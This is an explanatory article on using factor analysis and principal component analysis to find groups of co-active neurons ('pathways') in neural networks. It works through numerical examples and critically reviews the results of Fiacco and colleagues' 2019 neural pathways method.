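# Factor analysis for extracting latent pathways from neural network activity

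## Neurons, factors and loadings

Factor analysis describes many correlated measurements using a small number of unobserved variables, called factors. Psychologists devised it for test scores, and neuroscientists later applied it to brain recordings. In work on artificial neural networks, the measurements are the activity of individual neurons, and a factor represents a group of neurons, often in different layers, that tend to be active together. Fiacco, Choudhary and Rosé named such groups neural pathways in their 2019 paper *Deep Neural Model Inspection and Comparison via Functional Neuron Pathways*.

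### Activations, and the trouble with single neurons

An artificial neural network is made of layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron typically multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation, which changes with the network's input, while the weights stay fixed after training. For large language models, researchers often record the coordinates of a layer's output instead of single units. These coordinates also count as neurons below, because the same mathematics applies to them.

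Suppose a researcher runs M inputs through a network and records the activations of N neurons. These form the activation matrix A, with one row per input and one column per neuron. For ten thousand sentences and a thousand neurons, A has ten million entries. The neurons can come from one layer or many, and A doesn't include the connections between them.

The relation between neurons and functions may be many-to-many, as Fiacco and colleagues point out. For this reason, studying A one column at a time, by finding the inputs on which a neuron is most active and guessing its function from them, often fails. A neuron can be active for several unrelated reasons, and a high activation is not enough to tell which one applies. A function can also depend on hundreds of neurons, in which case each column contains only a small part of the evidence for it.

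*Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (Grant, Nestler and colleagues, 2023) discusses recordings of 80 neurons in the brain of a monkey as it reaches from a central point to one of eight targets on a circle. One plot shows each reach as a point whose coordinates are the firing rates of three of these neurons, and the points for different targets are mixed together. When the axes instead combine the activity of the whole population, the points separate by target.

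A simple model of these neurons shows how that can happen. Neuron i has a background rate bᵢ, an amplitude aᵢ and a preferred direction θᵢ, and on a reach of length r in direction θ it fires at the rate

fᵢ = bᵢ + ½ r aᵢ [1 + cos(θ − θᵢ)].

A reach 40 degrees to the left of the preferred direction produces the same rate as one 40 degrees to the right, so one neuron's rate does not determine the direction. Because cos(θ − θᵢ) equals cos θ cos θᵢ + sin θ sin θᵢ, the whole population's activity for reaches of a given length depends on just two changing quantities, cos θ and sin θ, and each neuron combines them in its own constant proportions. When Grant and colleagues simulate a hundred such neurons, the points form a ring. In factor analysis, cos θ and sin θ are the factors (apart from their scale) and the proportions are the loadings. In practice, the analyst does not know the formula and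 has to estimate the factors and loadings from the table of activity.

### The factor model

Let x be the list of N activations on one input, that is, one row of A written as a column. The model is

x = μ + Λf + ε.

- μ holds the mean activation of each neuron over all inputs.
- f holds the values of the K factors on this input, with K usually far smaller than N.
- Λ is the loading matrix, with N rows and K columns. Its entry λⱼₖ is the loading of neuron j on factor k.
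- ε holds what remains of each neuron's activation after the factors have made their contribution.

For a single neuron, the equation is xⱼ = μⱼ + λⱼ₁f₁ + λⱼ₂f₂ + … + εⱼ, with one term for each factor. The means and loadings are the same for every input, while f and ε vary.

The standard version assumes that the factors are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The remainders also have mean 0 and are uncorrelated with the factors and with each other. Setting each factor's variance to 1 is a convention. Factors are not observed, so their scale is arbitrary, and doubling a factor while halving its loadings leaves Λf unchanged. Many versions also assume that f and ε are normally distributed, which provides a likelihood to maximize when fitting the model, but the results below do not depend on this assumption.

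*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) fits factor models to the activations of two language models and describes the loadings in a column as the amounts by which each observed dimension changes when that factor varies. If λⱼₖ is 0.5, then raising factor k by one unit, with the other factors constant, raises the expected activation of neuron j by 0.5. Each column of Λ therefore describes one pathway, neuron by neuron, and each row lists all the pathways in which one neuron takes part. A function spread over many neurons appears as a column with many sizeable entries, and a neuron with several functions appears as a row with more than one sizeable entry.

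The model also has a consequence that can be checked against data. The covariance of two neurons is positive when they tend to rise above their means on the same inputs, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. To get all the covariances at once, subtract μ from x, multiply the result by its own transpose and average over inputs. The terms that mix f with ε average to zero, because factors and remainders are uncorrelated. The covariance matrix of the factors is the identity matrix. What is left is

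Cov(x) = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ,

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix holding the variances of the remainders, ψ₁ to ψ_N.

Off the diagonal, Ψ contributes nothing. The covariance of neurons i and j is the sum over factors of λᵢₖλⱼₖ, so everything two neurons have in common comes through the factors. On the diagonal, the variance of neuron j splits in two:

Var(xⱼ) = (λⱼ₁² + λⱼ₂² + …) + ψⱼ.

The sum of squared loadings is the neuron's communality, the variance it shares with other neurons through the factors. The remaining term ψⱼ is its uniqueness. Neuroscientists use other names for these quantities. *Size tuning of neural response variability in laminar circuits*, a study of macaque visual cortex, calls the diagonal of ΛΛᵀ each unit's shared variance and the rest its private variance.

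A factor model uses far fewer numbers than the covariance matrix it describes. A thousand neurons have 500,500 distinct variances and covariances, which a ten-factor model has to reproduce from 10,000 loadings and 1,000 uniquenesses. The model can fit some data badly.

Textbooks often call ε "error" or "noise", which makes uniqueness easy to misread. In a brain, ε is partly random, because a neuron does not fire identically on two identical trials. An artificial network normally gives the same activation every time it receives the same input, so its ε is mostly activity that the neuron does not share with the other neurons in the table through the K factors. Uniqueness also depends on which neurons are in the table. Williamson, Cowley and colleagues (2016) note in *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* that a neuron may vary together only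 with neurons that nobody recorded. Factor analysis then counts its variance as independent, and recording more neurons can cause some of that variance to be counted as shared. High uniqueness is not evidence that a neuron is unimportant to the network's output.

### Three neurons and one factor

For example, suppose we standardize three neurons by subtracting each neuron's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that each has variance 1. Suppose also that one factor accounts for everything they share, with loadings 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3.

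For a variable with variance 1, the squared loadings and the uniqueness must add up to 1. *Localizing synergies of hidden factors across complex systems* (Ontivero-Ortega, Mijatovic and colleagues, 2025) gives this identity for any number of factors. With a single factor, the uniqueness is 1 minus the squared loading.

| Neuron | Loading | Communality | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
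| 2 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Between standardized neurons covariance and correlation are the same thing, and with one factor each correlation is the product of two loadings:

- neurons 1 and 2: 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54
- neurons 1 and 3: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27
- neurons 2 and 3: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18

In this standardized case, a loading is also the correlation between the neuron and the factor, and its square is the share of the neuron's variance that the factor explains. Neuron 2 therefore has twice the loading of neuron 3 but four times the communality. Neuron 3 belongs to the pathway if the definition admits a loading of 0.3, even though 91 percent of its variance is unrelated to the pathway. Neurons in the same pathway can also be weakly correlated with each other. The correlation between neurons 2 and 3 is only 0.18, which would hardly show in a scatter plot. Williamson and colleagues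 summarize a whole population by averaging the shared fraction of each neuron's variance, which here is (0.81 + 0.36 + 0.09) / 3, or 42 percent.

An analyst can't observe the loadings and must recover them from the correlations. With three neurons and one factor, the squared loading of neuron 1 is the product of its correlations with the other two neurons, divided by the correlation between those two: 0.54 × 0.27 / 0.18 = 0.81, the square of 0.9. The same calculation gives squared loadings of 0.36 and 0.09 for the other two neurons. Three correlations determine three loadings exactly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the factor exists. With four or more neurons, there are more correlations than loadings (six and four for four neurons), so the one-factor model can fail to fit the data.

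### From test scores to neural networks

The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced factor analysis in 1904. Pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed that a single unobserved ability explained the correlations. Researchers now apply factor analysis in a similar way to the benchmark scores of language models. Each row of their table is a model, each column is a benchmark, and a factor is an ability on which models differ. In an activation matrix, each row is an input to the same network, and a factor is something that varies inside that network from one input to the next. The equations are identical, but a general ability factor across models doesn't show how the neurons within any one model group together.

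Neuroscientists had their own reason to adopt factor analysis once electrode arrays could record tens or hundreds of neurons at once. In *Dimensionality reduction for large-scale neural recordings*, Cunningham and Yu (2014) asked what one can learn from a population of neurons beyond what one learns by studying each individually. In *Gaussian-process factor analysis for low-dimensional single-trial analysis of neural population activity*, Yu, Cunningham and colleagues (2008) recorded 61 neurons in the motor and premotor cortex of a macaque as it planned and made reaches. They tested their models by leaving out one neuron at a time and predicting its activity from the others, on trials not used for fitting. Factor analysis gave smaller errors than probabilistic principal component analysis, a closely related model in which every neuron has the same unshared variance. Yu and colleagues attributed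 the advantage to the separate unshared variance, ψⱼ, that factor analysis fits for each neuron. The published comparison is narrow, covering 56 trials toward a single target, but the advantage held across a range of smoothing widths and numbers of factors.

Artificial networks are easier to study in one respect, because a researcher can record every neuron on as many inputs as the available compute allows. Fiacco and colleagues took the word "pathway" from neuroscience, but they ran principal component analysis on their activation matrices, not factor analysis in the strict sense. By 2026, Shafran and colleagues were fitting strict factor models, with uniquenesses, to two openly available language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

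### Shared activity is not wiring

A loading belongs to a neuron and a factor and is computed from activity alone, so it is misleading to picture a "pathway" as a road through the network. A connection weight belongs to a pair of neurons and describes how strongly the output of one enters the sum computed by the other. Two neurons in the same layer of a plain feed-forward network have no connection between them, yet they can be almost perfectly correlated if the same earlier neurons drive both. Conversely, a very large weight leaving a neuron whose activation hardly ever changes adds a near-constant to the next neuron's sum, and so produces almost no covariance. Fiacco and colleagues conclude that one has to find pathways by observing the network in use, not by dividing up the graph of its weights.

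Wiring shapes shared activity, and Williamson and colleagues measured how much in simulations where they knew every connection. They built two networks of spiking neurons, modelled on brain tissue, with 4,000 excitatory neurons each. In one, these neurons formed 50 densely connected clusters of 80. In the other, connections were equally likely everywhere. About 90 percent of the variance was shared in the clustered network. In the unclustered network, factor analysis found no shared variance with 1,200 trials, the number available from their animal recordings. With many more trials, it found about 20 percent, spread thinly over many dimensions.

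So neurons in a network full of connections can look independent in a modest sample. The clustered network had 50 clusters, but about 20 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the shared variance, so the factors did not simply copy the wiring. These were simulations of cortex with random connections, and a trained language model may behave differently, but they show that a pathway does not always correspond to one wired group.

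A pathway also differs from a route traced through the network's wiring, which interpretability researchers often call a circuit. Describing a circuit means claiming that one neuron drives another, which drives a third, until the signal ends in a particular output, whereas a pathway involves no order or direction of influence. Suppose a factor loads heavily on one neuron in layer 2 and another in layer 9. The early neuron may drive the later one, or both may depend separately on the same feature of the input, such as a capital letter. The loadings can be exactly the same in both cases because covariance is symmetric.

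The factors also depend on the choice of inputs. If every name in a data set is capitalized, neurons that respond to names and neurons that respond to capital letters will load on one factor. Adding lowercase text may split that factor in two, even though the network's weights have not changed.

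## The neural pathways method and its first results

Fiacco and colleagues wanted a way to compare networks with different internal designs. Such networks have no matching neurons to compare, but a researcher can look in each for a group of neurons that responds to, say, capital letters. The method works on networks that are already trained, and Fiacco and colleagues tested it on four, two for each of two language tasks. All four designs predate the dominance of transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. Three use LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a sentence one word at a time, updating a set of numbers that carries information forward. Fiacco, Adamson and Rosé (2023), in *Towards Extracting and Understanding the Implicit Rubrics*, later applied a similar approach to a transformer that grades essays.

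### The procedure

The method requires a network, some inputs, and two kinds of information about each input. The first is a metric of interest, which is the value the researcher wants to explain, such as the input's correct class. The second is what Fiacco and colleagues call task knowledge, which are labels marking whether the input has some property that might matter to the task, such as containing a capital letter. The procedure has six steps.

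1. Run the inputs through the network and record the activation matrix A.
2. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to A and keep the first K components. These are the pathways, and Fiacco and colleagues call the coefficients that tie neurons to them factor loadings.
3. Correlate each pathway's activity with the metric of interest across inputs.
4. For each labelled property, train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
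5. Compare each probe's weights with each pathway's loadings, neuron by neuron.
6. Infer from these comparisons what the pathways do.

PCA finds the weighted combination of neurons that varies most across inputs, then the one that varies most among those orthogonal to the first, and so on. Fiacco and colleagues chose it because it is simple and transparent, and left comparison with other techniques to future work.

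The 2019 study cites DeCoster's teaching notes, *Overview of Factor Analysis* (1998), for the term "factor loadings". DeCoster warns there that people often confuse PCA with factor analysis. Unlike factors, principal components mix shared and unique variance. DeCoster recommends PCA for condensing data and factor analysis for claims about what is responsible for the data. The 2019 study uses PCA to make claims of the second kind, so its "loadings" are not the λⱼₖ of the factor model. A neuron with large unique variance can dominate a component even if it shares little variance with other neurons.

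The probes in step 4 are logistic regressions. A probe estimates the probability that an input has the property as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + c)),

where x is the list of activations, w holds one weight per neuron and c is a constant. Fiacco and colleagues could have used small neural networks as probes, but then they would have had a second opaque model to interpret. Every neuron under study enters every probe, whatever its layer.

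Step 5 rests on an intuition about shape. If a pathway performs a function close to the labelled property, the neurons with the largest probe weights should also have the highest loadings. Spearman's rank correlation coefficient, ρ, measures how far two orderings agree. With N neurons and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (N(N² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a neuron's rank in one list and its rank in the other. Suppose five neurons have loadings 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 on a pathway, and weights 2.0, 0.4, 0.7, −0.1 and −0.5 in a probe. The orderings differ only in that the second and third neurons change places. Σd² is 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A value near 0 means that the two orderings have almost nothing to do with each other. Loadings and probe weights are different quantities, however, so a low ρ does not rule out a connection between a pathway and a property.

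The inference in step 6 requires three results: the pathway's activity correlates with the metric of interest, its loadings resemble the probe's weights, and the probe predicts the property well. From these, Fiacco and colleagues conclude that the network has learned the property and uses it in a way that can influence the metric. All three results are correlations, and the researchers did not alter any pathway to see whether the network's output changed.

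Researchers also can't use the procedure to name a function that nobody thought to label. Fiacco and colleagues acknowledge that it tests knowledge the researcher already has, and that partial knowledge gives only a partial understanding of the network. They suggest repeating the procedure with more labels as new ideas come up.

### The four networks

The first task was textual entailment, in which a network reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The data came from MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from several genres.

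One entailment network followed the design in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016). They argued that matching parts of two sentences is often sufficient to judge how the sentences are related. Suppose the premise is that Bob cannot sleep because of thunder and lightning. "Bob is awake" follows once "cannot sleep" is matched with "awake", and "It is sunny outside" conflicts with the premise once "sunny" is matched with "thunder and lightning".

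The network does this in three stages. It first computes a score eᵢⱼ = F(aᵢ)·F(bⱼ) for word i of the premise and word j of the hypothesis, where aᵢ and bⱼ are lists of numbers representing the words and F is a small network. It uses the scores to compute βᵢ, an average of the hypothesis words that gives more weight to those that better match word i. A second small network, G, then compares aᵢ with βᵢ and produces a list of numbers called a comparison vector. Finally, the network adds up these vectors over all the words of the premise, does the same in the other direction for the hypothesis, and classifies the pair from the two sums. The basic version ignores word order.

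The other entailment network was a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) encoder. It reads each sentence forwards and backwards and condenses it into a single list of numbers. A classifier then takes the two sentences' lists as input.

For both networks, Fiacco and colleagues recorded the representations of the two sentences just before classification. These neurons come from a single stage of each network, so the entailment experiment does not test whether pathways cut across layers. The metric of interest was the class of each sentence pair. Calculating a correlation requires numbers, but they do not state how they coded the three classes, which have no natural order. Coding contradiction, neutral and entailment as 0, 1 and 2 would give different coefficients from coding them in another order.

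The second task, named entity recognition, is to tag each word in a text with the kind of name it belongs to, such as a person's or an organization's, or as not part of a name. Both networks learned the task from the English part of CoNLL 2003, a standard data set. Each network combines a list of numbers representing each word with another summarizing its spelling, and passes the result to a BiLSTM that processes the whole sentence. A conditional random field (CRF) in the last layer then chooses the sequence of tags. The networks differ only in how they summarize spelling. One uses a convolutional neural network (CNN), which detects short patterns of characters, and the other uses a second BiLSTM.

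Here the activation matrix did span layers, including the outputs of the spelling component, the word representations and the outputs of the sentence-level BiLSTM. The aim was to explain why the two networks differed rather than why either was right, so the metric of interest was disagreement, set to 1 where their answers differed and 0 where they agreed.

| Network | F1 on development data | Pathways | Variance kept |
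|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 72.8 | 15 | 76.9% |
| BiLSTM encoder | 57.4 | 175 | 76.5% |
| CNN-BiLSTM-CRF | 94.4 | 40 | 74.5% |
| BiLSTM-BiLSTM-CRF | 83.7 | 35 | 75.1% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). Fiacco and colleagues did not tune the networks for performance, and the BiLSTM encoder looks weak even for its type. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, report about 70 percent accuracy for a simple BiLSTM on MultiNLI. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, but the gap is large enough that the results probably reflect these particular trained networks more than BiLSTMs in general.

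### Fifteen pathways against 175

Fiacco and colleagues kept enough components to account for about 75 percent of the variance in each activation matrix. They call this threshold arbitrary, a compromise between explaining more variance and having fewer pathways to interpret. The two entity recognizers needed similar numbers of pathways, but the two entailment networks needed very different numbers. On average, a pathway accounts for 5.1 percent of the variance in the decomposable attention network and 0.4 percent in the BiLSTM encoder. Fiacco and colleagues conclude that the decomposable attention network's representation is much more internally coherent.

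Other explanations are possible. Fiacco and colleagues do not report how many neurons each matrix contained, and a matrix with more neurons can need more components. The 75 percent is a share of total variance, which includes variance unique to single neurons, so the 175 components may partly reflect neurons that vary on their own. The decomposable attention network adds up one comparison vector per word. If the entries of those vectors are mostly positive, many of the sums will rise together on longer sentences, and this alone will let a few components capture much of the variance.

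The correlations with the metric of interest also differed between the two networks. In the decomposable attention network, three pathways correlated above 0.25 with the class of the pair. In the BiLSTM encoder, 14 pathways correlated with the network's prediction, but none above 0.2. Fiacco and colleagues infer that individual pathways are more informative about the decomposable attention network's predictions than about the BiLSTM encoder's.

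That holds for pathways taken one at a time, but it doesn't show that the 15 pathways explain more in total. Principal components are uncorrelated, so the share of a metric's variance that they explain together in a linear model is the sum of their squared correlations with it. Three correlations above 0.25 give at least 3 × 0.0625, or about 19 percent, while fourteen correlations of up to 0.2 could give as much as 14 × 0.04, or 56 percent. The published figures are therefore not enough to determine which network's pathways explain more together.

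For the entity recognizers, Fiacco and colleagues compared the five pathways in each network that best predicted disagreement. The average correlation was slightly higher (by 0.025) in the network with the CNN.

### What the probes detected

The labels for the entailment probes came from the stress tests of Naik and colleagues, who also included Rosé. They had examined the errors of a leading entailment model and automatically generated sentence pairs to target its weaknesses. Fiacco and colleagues pooled these pairs and trained a probe for each category to predict whether a pair belonged to it. The table gives the probe's F1 for each network and the highest ρ between the probe's weights and the loadings of any pathway. DA stands for decomposable attention.

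| Category | How to make a pair | F1, DA | F1, BiLSTM | Best ρ, DA | Best ρ, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | Replace a word with its antonym | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Numeric | Change a number, or add "more than" or "less than" | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Word overlap | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Negation | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
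| Length difference | Add "and true is true" to the premise five times | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Content-word swap | Misspell a noun or adjective | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Function-word swap | Misspell a conjunction, pronoun or article | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Keyboard swap | Replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Spelling swap | Exchange two adjacent letters | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

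Fiacco and colleagues treat the categories as types of reasoning and conclude that both networks encode them, the decomposable attention network more so. But the way Naik and colleagues built the pairs suggests a simpler explanation for several of the high scores. All the negation pairs share one added phrase, and all the word-overlap pairs share another. A probe can identify these categories even if the activations reflect only the presence of those phrases. Recognizing a category also doesn't mean answering its questions correctly. None of the six models Naik and colleagues tested got more than 53 percent of the negation pairs right.

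The largest gap between the networks is on antonyms, 0.93 against 0.38. Fiacco and colleagues cite this gap and the one on content-word swaps, 0.69 against 0.47, to suggest that the decomposable attention network may store more information about word meaning. The content-word category is poor evidence for this, because its pairs contain misspelled nouns and adjectives rather than ones replaced by words with a different meaning.

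The antonym gap may come from where Fiacco and colleagues recorded the activations. An antonym pair consists of an ordinary sentence and a copy with one word changed, so its distinguishing feature is that the two sentences are almost identical. The decomposable attention network has already compared the sentences when it forms the recorded representations, while the BiLSTM encoder has only encoded each sentence separately. A linear probe adds up a contribution from each neuron and has no term for the similarity between two sets of neurons. It would therefore struggle to detect near-identical sentences from the BiLSTM's activations, even if these held plenty of information about meaning. The numeric pairs fit this explanation. Their sentences also match closely, but Naik and colleagues took them from algebra problems, whose wording would identify them even from a single sentence. The BiLSTM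 probe scores 0.96 on these pairs.

Fiacco and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of the stress tests that Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) had just documented in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. Liu and colleagues trained entailment models, including a decomposable attention network, a little further on stress-test examples. For another model, ESIM, 100 examples closed over 90 percent of the performance gap on word overlap and negation. They concluded that these tests mostly exposed gaps in the training data, not an inability to handle the language. On the numeric test, three simple rules got more than 80 percent of the answers right. About 35 percent of its hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95 percent of those had the label "neutral". Every antonym pair had the label "contradiction", so anything in a network that tracks contradiction will also tend to track the antonym category.

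The labels for the entity recognizers were features that designers of older systems had built by hand, such as capitalization, digits and parts of speech. Fiacco and colleagues report that probes predicted 13 of 50 features almost perfectly, with F1 scores of about 0.9 or more, and that the two networks hardly differed on these features. Among the weaker probes, they see a trade-off in which the network with the CNN represents parentheses and digits more clearly and plural nouns and adjectives less clearly. The scores support this for plural common nouns (F1 of 0.24 with the CNN and 0.41 with the BiLSTM) and closing parentheses (0.58 and 0.38), but the scores for digits were nearly equal (1.00 and 0.99), and the BiLSTM was ahead by 0.01 on opening parentheses.

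### The weak match between probes and pathways

The probes often predicted well, but their weights bore little resemblance to the loadings of any pathway. Across both tasks, the best matches had ρ values from 0.04 to 0.29. Even the closest match accounts for only 8 percent (0.29²) of the variation in the neurons' ranks. For negation in the decomposable attention network, a probe with an F1 of 1.00 had a best match of ρ = 0.08. Each of these values is the highest among 15 to 175 candidates, so chance may account for part of it.

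The matches didn't separate the categories cleanly either. In the decomposable attention network, pathway 8 was the best match for three of the four kinds of misspelling. It may respond to misspelled words in general, but ρ was only between 0.08 and 0.11, which is weak evidence.

Fiacco and colleagues accept that the connection was weak. They think the networks do encode the stress-test categories, but probably as a by-product of some other function. They suggest that the entailment model may be "cheating" by relying on a bias that helps with the task but has little to do with the reasoning the task's creators intended. If many models behaved this way, they add, the task or the data set might be at fault. They cite other studies of entailment data that had reached similar conclusions.

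The weak match is not strong evidence of cheating, though cheating is plausible, and Naik and colleagues had already found that entailment models rely on the number of words the two sentences share. Nothing in ordinary MultiNLI pairs would lead a network to develop a separate function for sentences ending in "and true is true", so one would expect no matching pathway even in a network that doesn't cheat. The low ρ could also come from comparing loadings with probe weights, or from using PCA.

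The entity recognizers gave a similar result. The pathways that best matched the surface features mostly accounted for little variance, while those that best predicted disagreement between the networks accounted for a lot. Fiacco and colleagues conclude that both networks learned the surface features and that something else, which they do not identify, explains the networks' differences. They describe the method as a starting point for closer analysis.

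Their most concrete finding is a pathway in the network with the CNN. It accounted for a large share of the variance, included neurons from both the CNN and the LSTMs, and was typically active on words with capital letters. It was also active on "van" and "de", which are lowercase but form part of some surnames. Fiacco and colleagues take this to mean that the network had memorized exceptions to a rule about capitals. They found no such pathway in the other network.

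This is the only pathway crossing layers that the study describes, and the comparison with probes does not seem to have identified it. Fiacco and colleagues number pathways from 0 in descending order of the variance they explain. In this network, the best match for the capital-letter probe was pathway 35 of 40, with a ρ of 0.11, so it was among the pathways that explained the least variance. The description of the capital-letter pathway is instead based on the words that activated it. However, a pathway that responds to words likely to belong to a name would also be active on most capitalized words and on "van" and "de", without any rule about capitals or list of exceptions. Capitalized words that are not names, such as ordinary words at the start of a sentence, would help distinguish the two interpretations.

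## Extracting loadings from an activation matrix

Three common ways to get loadings from an activation matrix are principal component analysis, maximum-likelihood factor analysis, and independent component analysis (ICA). Fiacco and colleagues used principal component analysis. The contents and scale of the matrix can matter more than the choice of method.

### Rows and columns

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate list of activations for each one. A row of A can stand for a single token or for something larger. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, sampled one million token positions from a collection of documents and recorded the activations at each with the preceding text in place. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) instead uses one row for each role that a language model plays, which gives 377 to 463 rows depending on the model. The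 components of that matrix describe how roles differ, and they explain only 19 to 34 percent of the variance in the same models' activations on ordinary chat responses.

Another option is to average activations within groups before extracting loadings. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) studies a model that plays many rounds of a game, and averages its activations across games for each combination of round, choice, reasoning level and layer. The stated reason is that PCA on individual games would mix several sources of variance. However, averaging removes any pathway that varies only within a group. It also leaves fewer rows, and M rows can support at most M − 1 components after centring.

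Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the output of the previous layer, so coordinate 50 after layer 10 and coordinate 50 after layer 11 correlate strongly because most of the value carries over. If both are columns in the matrix, a factor can span many layers even when those layers do nothing together. An analyst can reduce this problem by recording what each layer adds instead of the running total. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) does this for the feed-forward part of every layer. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) analyses each layer separately, because models with six or seven billion parameters can have millions of neurons, so it can't find a pathway that crosses layers.

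### Centring and scaling

Centring subtracts each neuron's mean over all inputs, which corresponds to μ in the factor model. Without centring, the first component tends to point towards the mean activation and shows little about how inputs differ.

Standardizing also scales the variances to 1, as in the earlier three-neuron example. Liu, Ning and colleagues do this to every neuron, as is common in brain imaging. *The Assistant Axis*, however, uses "standardized" to mean only that the mean is subtracted.

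A third operation, used by Liu and Han, divides each row by its length (the square root of its sum of squares) so that no single token can dominate the fit. This discards the overall size of each token's activations, whereas standardizing discards differences in scale between neurons.

Maximum-likelihood factor analysis and PCA respond differently to the scale of the columns. If an analyst multiplies one neuron's activations by 10, its maximum-likelihood loadings grow tenfold, its uniqueness grows a hundredfold, and the rest of the factor model stays the same. In PCA, the same change can produce a different first component.

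### PCA by singular value decomposition

Let X be the centred activation matrix, with M rows and N columns. PCA takes four steps.

1. Factor X into three matrices, X = UDVᵀ. This is the singular value decomposition. The columns of U and of V are orthogonal and have length 1, and D is a diagonal matrix of singular values d₁ ≥ d₂ ≥ ….
2. Compute the variance of each component, ℓₖ = dₖ² / (M − 1). These are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and the columns of V are its eigenvectors.
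3. Divide ℓₖ by the sum of all the eigenvalues to get the share of total variance that component k explains, and keep the first K components.
4. Multiply each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue. The loading of neuron j on component k is λⱼₖ = vⱼₖ√ℓₖ.

The fourth step rescales the components to variance 1, the same as the factors in the factor model, so that component loadings can be compared with factor loadings.

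### Factor analysis by expectation-maximization

Maximum-likelihood factor analysis assumes that f and ε are normally distributed and looks for the Λ and Ψ that make the observed activations most probable. No general formula gives the answer directly, because finding the loadings by ordinary regression requires the factor values, and estimating the factor values requires the loadings. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between estimating the factor values and updating the loadings.

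Let C be the covariance matrix of the recorded activations. The algorithm starts with a chosen K and initial values for Λ and Ψ, then repeats two steps.

1. The expectation step estimates the factors from the current loadings. It computes B = Λᵀ(ΛΛᵀ + Ψ)⁻¹, a matrix with K rows and N columns, and estimates the factor values on an input as B(x − μ). It also computes F = I − BΛ + BCBᵀ, the expected average of ffᵀ over all inputs. The term I − BΛ is there because the factor values remain uncertain even when the loadings are known.
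2. The maximization step updates the parameters. The new loading matrix is CBᵀF⁻¹, in effect a regression of every neuron on the estimated factors. The new uniquenesses are the diagonal entries of C − ΛBC, with the new Λ.

The likelihood never falls from one pass to the next, and the analyst stops when it hardly rises. The result may be only a local maximum, so several starting points are worth trying. A neuron's uniqueness can also shrink towards zero, which means that one factor, or a combination of factors, is just reproducing that neuron.

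PCA has no counterpart to Ψ, but when all the uniquenesses equal σ², its first K components span the same space as the factors. The covariance matrix is then ΛΛᵀ + σ²I, and adding σ²I raises every eigenvalue by σ² without changing any eigenvector. The PCA loadings are still too large, because PCA scales them by √ℓₖ, whereas the factor model uses √(ℓₖ − σ²). Probabilistic PCA, the equal-uniqueness model that Yu and colleagues tested, uses the corrected scaling.

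### Four neurons

A small example shows how much the methods' results can differ. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 each have variance 1, and every pair of them has covariance 0.5. Neuron 4 is independent of the others and has variance 100. In the correct one-factor description, the first three neurons have equal loadings, and the product of any two must equal their covariance of 0.5. Each of these loadings is therefore √0.5, or about 0.71, and neuron 4 has a loading of 0.

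| Neuron | Variance | PCA, first component | Factor analysis | PCA after standardizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

On the unstandardized data, the eigenvalues are 100, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The first component is neuron 4 alone, and it explains 100/103, or 97 percent, of the variance. An analyst who kept enough components to reach 75 percent, as Fiacco and colleagues did, would stop after this component and miss the only group of neurons in the data. Factor analysis finds the group. Neuron 4 shares no variance with the others, so all of its variance goes into its uniqueness of 100, and the other three neurons have uniquenesses of 0.5.

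After standardization, the eigenvalues are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the first eigenvector has entries of 1/√3 for neurons 1 to 3. PCA now finds the right group, but the loadings are √2/√3, or about 0.82. The squared loading is 0.67, so the component appears to explain two thirds of each neuron's variance, although the neurons share only half. The squared loading is too high because the component is a sum of the three neurons and so includes the unshared part of each.

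EM can correct the inflated PCA loadings. Starting from loadings of 0.82 and the matching uniquenesses, the first three passes give loadings of 0.80, 0.77 and 0.75, and later passes approach 0.71. PCA also inflates loadings less in larger groups. With 30 neurons instead of three, still correlated at 0.5, the PCA loadings would be 0.72. PCA on standardized data may therefore be close enough for pathways that involve hundreds of neurons, but it will overstate the loadings in small groups.

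### Very large activations in transformers

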